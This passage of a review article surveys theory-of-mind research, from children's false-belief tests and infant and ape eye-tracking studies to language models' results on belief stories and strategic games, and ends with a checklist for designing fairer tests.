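| Change of location | Where is the chocolate now? | The child missed the move, and says "cupboard" because she thinks the chocolate is there |
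| Unexpected contents | What is really in the box? | The child says "crayons" because she still thinks it holds crayons |
| Second-order | Does Mary know where the van is? | The child says "park" because she thinks Mary is mistaken |
| Second-order | Does John know that the driver told Mary? | The child lost track of who heard what |

Control questions can't show whether a child who fails a false-belief test has trouble reasoning about minds in particular or reasoning in general, so Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith compared groups of children. Autistic children often fail these tests even when they reason well about physical events, while children with Down syndrome of the same mental age often pass.

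### What children answer at different ages

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the results of 591 experimental conditions. Its main analysis covered 362 conditions in which children judged somebody else's belief. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months and did better than chance from about their fourth birthday. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.94 per year, so at 56 months about 75% of answers were correct.

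The youngest children consistently named the place where the chocolate really was. They weren't guessing, since guessing between two places would give about 50% correct answers. In the conditions that met the analysis's standards, children averaged 98% on the control questions, so most had followed the story.

Children failed about as often whether the test was about locations or contents, whether Maxi was a puppet or a person, and whether they were asked where he would look or what he would think. They failed just as often when asked what they themselves had believed earlier. A three-year-old who had expected crayons would often say, after seeing the sweets, that she had expected sweets all along.

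Other changes did help. Having someone move the chocolate to trick Maxi raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.90, and having it gone altogether by the time of the question raised them by a factor of 2.17. Either change would lift a score of 50% to about two-thirds. But both helped younger and older children about equally, so they don't explain why younger children do worse. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really does change at this age. In *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) replied that the analysis is useful for choosing methods but doesn't show which mechanism develops.

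Passing may not require an understanding of belief either. Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children know that seeing leads to knowing, but not that knowledge lasts once the situation has changed. Such a child thinks that Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is when he comes back, and expects him to look in the wrong place. With only two places to look, this gives the correct answer if the chocolate was moved, but if nobody moved it, the child wrongly expects Maxi to look in the empty drawer. A test therefore needs true-belief stories in which the character leaves and comes back, as in the false-belief ones.

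False belief is also only one of several things that children come to understand. In 2004, Wellman and David Liu put five of them in order of difficulty for North American and European preschoolers:

1. Two people can want different things.
2. Two people can believe different things.
3. Someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside.
4. Someone can believe something false.
5. Someone can feel one emotion and show another.

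*Children's Understanding of the World*, a textbook chapter, reports that the order differs for Chinese and Iranian preschoolers. A set of tests like this gives more information than a single pass mark. If a machine passes the fourth test but fails the third, its score on the fourth probably doesn't mean what it would for a child.

### The dispute over infants

If three-year-olds fail because the questions are hard to understand or answer, tests without questions might show that they understand more. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon measured how long 15-month-olds looked at an actor searching for a toy, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes, the infants looked longer when the actor searched where the toy had moved in her absence than when she searched where she had left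 it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, though other researchers think a simpler representation could produce the same expectation.

Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra used eye tracking to measure where two-year-olds looked *before* an actor reached for an object. The children looked towards the place where she wrongly believed it to be. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to repeat this, the first with 48 children and the second with another 78.

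Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, found a likely reason. Their team included two of the original experimenters and showed the original videos to 160 toddlers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's belief. Since the method couldn't detect this simple prediction, it couldn't detect a harder one that depends on belief. The failure to replicate therefore doesn't count against infant theory of mind, but it does remove an important piece of evidence for it.

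ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, therefore started with an easier question. Its study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people look in different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Toddlers had anticipated simple goal-directed actions in pilot studies, so the method is a less likely explanation for this result than for the earlier failures. The toddlers may still have found the task too demanding, and the study did not test false beliefs.

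### Whether apes read minds or behaviour

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted the eye-tracking test for 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In their first video, someone in a King Kong suit hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The man leaves to fetch a stick. While he is gone, Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man then comes back to hit him. The experimenters recorded which haystack each ape looked at first as the man walked between them.

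The video included several controls. Kong had left, so his real location couldn't attract the apes' attention. In a second version, the man saw Kong change haystacks and missed only his escape, so an ape that always looked at the first hiding place would be wrong. Twelve people who saw only the man's approach couldn't tell which way he would turn, so his movements didn't reveal it.

The apes tended to look at the haystack where the man should have thought Kong was, but the result was not statistically significant in this experiment alone. When the apes watched again, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, which was also not significant. The evidence was stronger when the experimenters pooled the two rounds, or combined the first with a second experiment about a stone hidden under a box. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues followed up with an inanimate version in *A test of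 the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017) to check that the apes weren't merely responding to the pattern of movement.

None of this answers an objection that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli has pressed for decades. An ape may have learned or inherited the rule that individuals search for things where they last saw them. It could use that rule to predict the man's behaviour without attributing any belief to him.

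*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a barrier that the apes had never seen anyone use. For some apes the barrier was opaque. For others it looked the same from a distance but was made of mesh that they could see through up close. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man goes behind the barrier while Kong moves an object and takes it away. The apes could work out whether the man had seen this only from their own experience of the barrier.

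Apes that knew the barrier was opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man should have thought the object was, while the others showed no preference. But the two groups did not differ in where they looked first, which had been the main measure in 2016. The result also doesn't rule out a more abstract rule, such as "individuals search where they last had a clear view of the thing".

A newer dispute is over whether apes recognize ignorance in others. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports a test in which three bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A human partner sat behind a barrier, with or without a window, and then had to find the food for them. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden.

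Royka and Santos (2025) replied in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* that a prisoner might point out a key to a passing stranger without knowing what the stranger knows. The bonobos may likewise have made no assumption about their partner's mind. To show that they understand ignorance, the bonobos would have to predict something from it, for example by being surprised when an ignorant person finds food in one of 50 places on the first try.

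*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) offered a simpler explanation. During practice, the partner always saw the hiding and handed over the food, so the bonobos could have learned that they didn't need to point when he had seen it. When he hadn't seen it and they didn't point, they got the food only a third of the time. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agreed that their experiment alone can't rule out the first of these explanations, but thought that other studies of apes fit better with the bonobos attributing ignorance to their partner.

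### An infant test for machines

Infant tests don't use language, so researchers can adapt them for programs that process scenes instead of text. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) does this with simple animated agents. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists the five expectations it covers:

- An agent takes an efficient route to its goal, unless there is evidence that it doesn't.
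- An agent keeps going for the object it has chosen before.
- A different agent may prefer a different object.
- An agent goes for a goal it can reach if it can't reach another.
- An agent takes a preliminary step if it needs to, such as clearing the way.

In each episode, the program watches eight scenes that show how an agent behaves, then a ninth that either fits that behavior or doesn't. It passes if it rates the implausible ending as more surprising than the plausible ending of a matched episode. This rating serves the same purpose as looking time in studies of infants.

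Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested 11-month-olds and several neural networks on these tasks in 2023. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to move efficiently, and the networks did not reproduce what the infants knew. The 2022 Bayesian model did better, but its designers had built in assumptions about agents and their preferences, and they knew the five tasks beforehand. Its success suggests that those assumptions are enough for the tasks, but not that a machine would learn them from experience. None of the five tasks involves a false belief, so even a perfect score would not show whether a program could predict where Maxi will look.

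### Why a child's test may not suit a language model

Unlike a three-year-old, a language model has probably been trained on the literature about the Sally-Anne test, and changing the names doesn't solve this. In Gabay and colleagues' puzzles, models could handle a new story but not a new pattern of who could see whom, so new items need a new structure as well as new wording.

A test-taker can also score well on a set of stories by using a shortcut, such as always naming the first location. A designer can catch this by writing several versions of each story. The table lists versions of a story about Ann's notebook, which starts in the drawer, and shows the versions for which each of four shortcuts gives the right answer.

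| Version | Correct answer | "Where the notebook is" | "Where it was first" | "People who left are wrong" | "Where she last saw it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is away when Carol moves it | Drawer | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Ann stays and watches the move | Cupboard | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Ann goes away, but nobody moves it | Drawer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Ann is away for the move, but both containers are transparent and she looks at them when she returns | Cupboard | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
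| Ann is away for the move, then reads a note about it | Cupboard | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Two of the shortcuts get 80% of the questions right, so an average score could be misleading. If the designer counts a story as passed only when all five answers are right, every shortcut scores zero, and guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. A model could still pass with a rule that covers seeing, reading and hearing about the notebook, but following a rule that broad is close to keeping a record of what Ann believes.

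Children and language models also have different limits. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes reviewed 102 studies of 9,994 children and found that false-belief scores are moderately related to executive function, which includes holding information in mind and resisting a tempting answer. A language model has the whole story in its input, so asking where Ann first put the notebook rules out very little. It is more useful to ask about details the model may misread, such as whether Ann could see into the cupboard.

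A pass mark set on children doesn't transfer to machines, so saying that a model performs "at the level of a four-year-old" tells a reader little about what it can do. For children, passing at four tends to come with other abilities, but we can't assume the same of a model that learned in a completely different way. Scores aren't directly comparable even between groups of children. In Wellman and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, so where American children scored 50%, Australian children of the same age would score about 69%.

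### A checklist

- Write new items with new structures, and keep them private until the test is over.
- Give each false-belief story matched true-belief and transparent-container versions, and score them as a set.
- Ask control questions, and report how many items the system fails on them. Dropping those items without saying so makes the rest look better.
- Include a version without minds. In the photograph test, which Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990, someone photographs an object before it moves, and the question is where it is in the picture. A system that fails this as well as the belief question may have trouble with outdated information in general. If it passes both, it may simply be good at keeping track of outdated information.
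- Test people on the identical items under the same conditions. You and colleagues' pilot fell short of this, because people had to answer from memory.
- Run each item several times, because a language model's answers can vary, and use many different stories. With 20 stories and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. With 200 it is about 3. Repeating the same 20 stories shows how consistent the model is on them, but not how it would do on others.
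- Claim no more than the test covers. "It predicts where people will look for moved objects in short English stories" is a claim that such a test can support. "It has a theory of mind" is not.

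## How language models do on stories about other people's beliefs

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on stories that psychologists wrote to test children, along with thousands of new ones. Some researchers concluded from the scores that models work out what the characters believe, while others concluded that models have learned how such stories usually end. Models have improved quickly since then, so a failure reported in 2023 may no longer occur.

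### Claims and answers in 2023 and 2024

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well on classic theory-of-mind tasks as nine-year-olds. The version he published in 2024 used a stricter test of 40 tasks, each with eight stories: a false-belief story, three stories in which the character isn't mistaken, and the same four with the answers swapped. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered all 16 questions about its stories, which a model guessing between two answers would do once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

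Ullman (2023) replied to the first version within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In the standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label or had filled the bag herself.

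Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, because nobody who understood where Sam's belief comes from would fail in this way. Kosinski's later version partly meets this objection, since its tasks about mislabelled containers include a story in which the container is open. But GPT-4 also had weaknesses. Keller and Eisenmann describe research in which large models passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but sometimes failed reworded versions.

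In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs, did better on irony, and did worse at noticing a faux pas, such as insulting somebody's curtains without knowing she has just bought them. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 did worse on faux pas because it tended not to commit to an answer about what the speaker knew. Llama 2 did better than people on the faux pas stories, apparently because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

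In 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM matched or came close to adult performance on statements up to the sixth order, by their count. A statement's order alone doesn't show how many different views a model had to keep apart, as You and colleagues later pointed out about other tests.

### What models learn from text

Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether a test was in the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Each model received 16 versions of each of 12 short stories, 192 passages in all. In every story, John puts something in one place and another character moves it. John is present for the move in half of the versions and away in the rest. The last sentence begins either "John thinks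 the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The versions also vary the order in which the passage mentions the two places, so a model can't score well by always naming the place mentioned last.

The models didn't have to answer a question. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible next words:

log odds = log P(first place) − log P(new place)

If a book is moved from a box to a basket, and a model gives "box" a probability of 30% and "basket" 10%, the log odds for the box are log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers count that as predicting the box, which is right if John was away during the move and wrong if he watched it.

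The models got 56.4% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, got 74.5%. Of 613 people who each completed one passage, 82.7% were right. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. The largest model in the main comparison had about 32 billion parameters, so these scores show what fairly small models pick up from text and are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

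*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages and looked at the two halves of the test separately. Larger models did better than smaller ones when John had missed the move, but worse when he had watched it.

Models also did better on the false-belief passages and worse on the true-belief ones when the last sentence used "John thinks" instead of "John goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to how people use "thinks". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model that has learned this from ordinary text will predict that John is wrong whenever the sentence uses "thinks".

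Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and established that the test stories were not in it, so at least those models had not memorised the answers. They also found that the pattern began to form in OLMo 2 while it was learning to predict text. Later training to follow instructions weakened the pattern, but training to reason strengthened it. They add that a model might really reason about John's belief and still answer wrongly because the word "thinks" interferes.

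Larger models more readily assume that characters are mistaken, much as some preschoolers assume that people who left the scene are wrong. On a test made up only of false-belief stories, this habit would look like understanding and would be part of the reason larger models score higher.

### Altered stories and longer reasoning

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) expanded Ullman's handful of examples into a systematic test. They wrote seven basic stories and altered each in up to ten ways, which gave 1,088 questions including the controls. Six open models from 2023 and 2024 answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing down the character's belief at every sentence. The table shows their average accuracy on the questions about the character's belief.

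| Change to the story | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
| The object is *on* something instead of *in* it | 33% | 24% |
| The character can't understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| The character filled or labelled the container herself | 46% | 50% |
| The question is about a different character | 72% | 77% |
| The object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
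| The story has irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| The character can infer the answer from past experience | 51% | 52% |
| A known trickster tells the character something | 36% | 61% |
| The character has to infer the contents from someone's feelings | 38% | 26% |

With two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would score about 50%. Scores near 30% mean that the models usually gave the answer to the unaltered story. They did poorly when the change affected what the character could see or work out. Irrelevant details did not lower scores on average, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the errors.

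Written reasoning helped most with the unaltered stories and the trickster, and made results worse in four rows. In one of the stories about feelings, Esther's parents give her a present with a note saying she will like it. She has told them that the only sweets she loves are chocolate truffles, so she should expect truffles, although the box contains licorice. The clue is early and indirect, and a model that updates its account of Esther's belief one sentence at a time can lose that clue as it goes. Correct reasoning correlated with correct answers (0.31 to 0.58, depending on the model), so many wrong answers probably came from wrong reasoning steps.

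Each score for a single model is based on only about 8 to 14 questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Nickel and colleagues also did not test people on the altered questions, some of which may be hard for people too.

None of the six models had been through the newer training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four that had: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four got full marks on three first-order Sally-Anne stories, and all but Grok-3-mini did so on three second-order ones. Most of the models that van Duijn and colleagues tested in 2023 had done worse than children aged seven to ten.

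De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations. Claude earned 71% of the points with reasoning switched on and 50% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the label, and corrected itself only when asked why.

Nearly every model failed on two kinds of altered story. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he comes back, but Claude labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would go to the chest. GPT-5 earned half marks on the transparent containers, and no other model earned any points on either kind.

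De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. But if their numbering follows Ullman's, as the labels indicate, the models did well on their version of the transparent bag story, which a reader also has to picture. A tendency to treat characters as mistaken would explain the models' errors at least as well, since no character should end up mistaken in the two stories they failed. The answer key is also somewhat doubtful, because Adu might walk to the chest before he looks around, and nobody checked how people answer.

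Language models show the same tendency in a much larger set of results, which de Haan and colleagues take from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a reworded version of the ToMi stories.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
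| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

o1-preview solved every false-belief question but got nearly two-thirds of the others wrong, a gap hidden by its average score, which was somewhat higher than GPT-4o's. More reasoning didn't reliably fix this. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased o1's score on the true-belief questions from 37% to 49% but lowered o3-mini's from 65.5% to 28.5%.

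By January 2026, the leading models no longer failed the plain stories, and most of Ullman's changes to the label no longer misled them, but they still made mistakes when a character should have been right. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models also score close to perfect on several older tests if they write out their reasoning, so those tests show little about where models fail. For models released in 2026, the most informative scores come from harder tests, such as You and colleagues' fourth-order questions, where GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models averaged only about 60% with extended thinking.

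### Using a belief and remembering an old one

A model can correctly identify a character's belief but fail to use it when predicting what the character will do. Gu and colleagues designed SimpleToM in 2024 to test for this. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models infer mental states implicitly. In one story, a can of crisps in a supermarket contains mould, and Mary takes the can to the till. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Models of the time usually answered correctly that Mary was unaware of the mould, but many still predicted that she would report it.

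Saxena and colleagues' 2026 results for Llama 3.1 8B show the same gap. The model predicted the behaviour less accurately than random guessing between two actions would, so it must often have predicted from the facts of the story rather than from the character's mental state. Reminding it of the mental state helped, so part of the problem was that it didn't use what it could already infer. A model that reasons at length could give itself that reminder, but Saxena and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so it is unsettled whether the leading models of 2026 do this.

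People's beliefs also change during a conversation, and their earlier beliefs can still matter. Suppose Ann told Carol yesterday that the notebook was in the drawer, but has since found it in the cupboard. To explain why Carol is now searching the drawer, Ben has to remember Ann's old belief as well as her new one.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested language models with 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations between two characters. In one conversation, Alex assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Some questions are about what he believed before, what he believes now, and when he changed his mind. Others are about false beliefs and what one speaker thinks the other believes.

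Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 63.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were fairly good at identifying what a character believed after the change but much worse at identifying what he had believed before it. All of them, including the larger ones, also did worse on the earlier belief than on ordinary false-belief questions.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the way new information interferes with people's memory of old information. The comparison is limited because the models had the whole conversation in their input and could have used any line. They seem to have relied on the wrong one. It is also hard to tell how many of the recorded errors were real, because language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, and a wrong answer key would cause a correct answer to be marked as an error. The six models tested were mostly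 small or from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 may do better.

### Testing for one theory behind the answers

A high score on any of these tests doesn't show how a model got its answers. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that people and models can make identical choices through different processes. Similarly, somebody who has memorised the routes between ten pairs of stations can answer questions about those routes as well as somebody with a map, but the person with the map is likely to do better when a station closes or the question is about the way back.

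In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-4o had a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, even if it differed from a human one. They tested the model in November 2024, so their results are for a model that is now old.

In their first set of stories, Jason is in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked about all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents, and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each container. Its predictions agreed best with a rule that combines Jason's beliefs, his desires and the walking distance. Rules that left out one or more of these factors matched its predictions less closely.

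The second set had the same logic but a different setting. A visitor to a film festival can see one film that starts in 5 minutes or another that starts in 90, so genres replace the fruits and the wait replaces the walk. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both settings, its answers in the first should predict its answers in the second. The table shows the correlations between the two sets of answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

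| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether the model's predictions were consistent with its explanations. Suppose Jason thinks that the apples are in the box and the oranges are in the basket. A model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he likes only oranges, 0.05 if he likes only apples, and 0.05 if he likes both. If the three cases are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, then by Bayes' rule the probability that he likes only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 90%. If the model's explanation is instead that he probably likes apples, it contradicts the model's own predictions.

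GPT-4o's explanations did not match its predictions in this way in either setting. The researchers also ran a more lenient check, without Bayes' rule, of whether the model's explanation would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. The model fell short on that too. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it gives sensible answers without a unified theory behind them. Its predictions about Jason looked human-like on their own, and the problem appeared only when the researchers compared sets of answers that ought to depend on each other.

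The evidence that GPT-4o is inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that it lacks any theory of mind. Walking fifty steps and waiting an hour and a half are different demands, so it could be sensible to predict that someone would walk for a favourite fruit but not wait for a favourite film. In the first setting, the right answer was the nearby box in 85% of cases, so the correlation for actions depends heavily on the remaining 15% and on small differences in the model's confidence. GPT-4o also had to answer in a fixed format, and a model that reasons first might be more consistent, as Claude was on the altered stories.

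Another reply is that people are inconsistent too, so such lapses don't rule out a theory of mind. In Trott and colleagues' data, people were wrong about one passage in six, and they attributed false beliefs more readily after "John thinks". John had seen the same events in both versions, so a consistent reader would have given the same answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues add that adults find the true-belief passages slightly harder than the false-belief ones, as models do.

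But people's answers depended more on what John had seen than any model's did, and the gap between true and false beliefs was much larger in models. The effect of "thinks", however, was about as strong in people as in a typical model, so people may have picked up that habit from language as well. Each person completed only one passage, so these data can't show how consistent any one person is. A direct test would give the same people both the fruit and the film stories and calculate the same correlations. If people's correlations were also about 0.5, the result for GPT-4o would mean much less.

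Better stories can make a lucky pass less likely. *OmniToM* (2026) has models extract the characters' beliefs from a story themselves, so a shortcut for picking the right option doesn't help. *CogToM* (2026) adds other mental states, with questions such as whether someone who caused harm meant to. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests. That would be a loss, because stories with matched controls revealed models' tendency to predict that characters will be wrong.

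Even a perfect set of stories would test only how well a model answers questions about what it reads. The writer has already chosen which events matter and put them into words, and the characters never react to the model's answer. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail to use information about a partner when choosing its own move. Researchers call the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind. Using that information to choose a move is called functional theory of mind, and it requires a different kind of test.

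## How language models do when they must act on what others think

Suppose a language model is playing rock-paper-scissors against Ann, who expects it to play rock. The model needs literal theory of mind to say that she expects rock, and functional theory of mind to work out that she will play paper and respond with scissors. Riemer and colleagues, who drew this distinction in 2025, argued that question-based tests may overstate how well a model deals with other agents.

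A winning move can also wrongly suggest that the model considered what Ann expects. It might have played scissors simply because scissors won the last round. To find out how deeply a player reasons, researchers either design a game where each depth of reasoning leads to a different action, or record many actions and check which way of reasoning predicts them best.

### A different action for every depth

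*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, by Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar, states that a game can reveal a player's level in a level-k model only if players at different levels within the range of interest choose different actions.

The negotiation over a fixed stock of items does not meet this condition. For example, the stock might be four apples and three pears. If a level-0 player claims three apples and one pear, a level-1 player claims the remaining apple and two pears. A level-2 player then makes the same claim as the level-0 player.

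In Zhang and Sarkar's Ring 11–20 game, five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player receives that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player asks for 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to ask for 20, so it asks for 17 to receive 27.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
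|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

The pattern of subtracting 3 ends at level 4. Against two neighbours who ask for 11, a player earns 18 by undercutting to 8, 20 by asking for 20 with no bonus, and 21 by asking for 18. A model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8, which is not the answer at any level. The answer at level 10 is 20 again, so the game can identify levels only up to 9.

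Zhang and Sarkar adapted three other games to meet the same condition. In a version of the shekel game with numbers from 50 to 70, each further level of reasoning lowers a player's request by 2. In an all-pay auction, two players bid up to 10 for a prize of 12 and both pay their bids, so each further level raises the bid by 1. In the Nash demand game, two players divide 20. If their demands total more than 20, the player who demanded less receives 80% of that demand and the other receives nothing, so each further level lowers the demand by 1, until the last step.

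Four models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9, which required depths of 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model had to infer the level and could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions. A program generated these actions by quantal response, so they included mistakes. The table shows the percentage of actions that matched the required depth, first when the prompt gave the level and then when the model had to infer it from the clearest histories.

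| Model | Shekel game, altered | Ring 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 |

When the prompt gave the level, three of the models could follow a chain of best responses far deeper than people usually do. Qwen and DeepSeek did nearly as well in the ring game as in the others, so they weren't just extending a simple pattern. Claude was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It usually calculated each step correctly, but beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step too early. In all four models, the action nearly always fitted the model's written belief about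 its opponent.

The low scores in the second condition are partly a product of the scoring method. Zhang and Sarkar count an action as correct if it is the best response to the opponent's *most likely* action. If the opponent makes mistakes, another action may earn more on average. By the study's formula, a level-5 opponent in the Nash demand game demands 15 about half the time, and usually a little less otherwise. Against this opponent, a demand of 12 earns about 8.4 on average but counts as an error, while the "correct" demand of 14 earns about 5.5.

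The same problem affects the auction. Against a level-5 bidder, the bid scored as correct, 6, earns about 3.0 on average, while a bid of 7 earns about 3.9. This may be why so few bids matched the required depth, although 77.5% to 89.5% came within one level of it. Even in the altered shekel game, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials against the deepest opponent, where the scoring required 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice, but 70 earns 70 for certain, while 50 earns about 68 on average against an opponent that errs this often. A score below 3% therefore doesn't show that the models failed to understand the opponent. A fairer score would compare what each action earned with the most the model could have earned.

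When given the histories, models were more accurate if their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected *them* to do. Qwen, for instance, was right 29.6% of the time when it mentioned this and 12.4% when it didn't. These remarks may have helped, or the models may have made them mostly when the history was easy to read. Claude made them in only 6% of trials, yet it was slightly more accurate overall than the other three models.

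### Opponents that respond to the player

Sohail and colleagues had 2,099 language model agents and 251 people play repeated games against programs that, unlike a fixed list of past actions, changed in response to what the player did. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, and the program is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. Over 150 rounds, the program tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations.

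The researchers fitted several learning rules to each group's choices. In reinforcement learning, the player repeats choices that have been rewarded and doesn't model the employer. In fictitious play, the player estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses the best response to that rate. In influence play, the player also considers how their own choices affect the employer's expectations. For example, an employee who has shirked for several rounds would start to expect an inspection and go back to work.

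Some models also played with a prompt called social chain-of-thought, which asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | Reinforcement learning |
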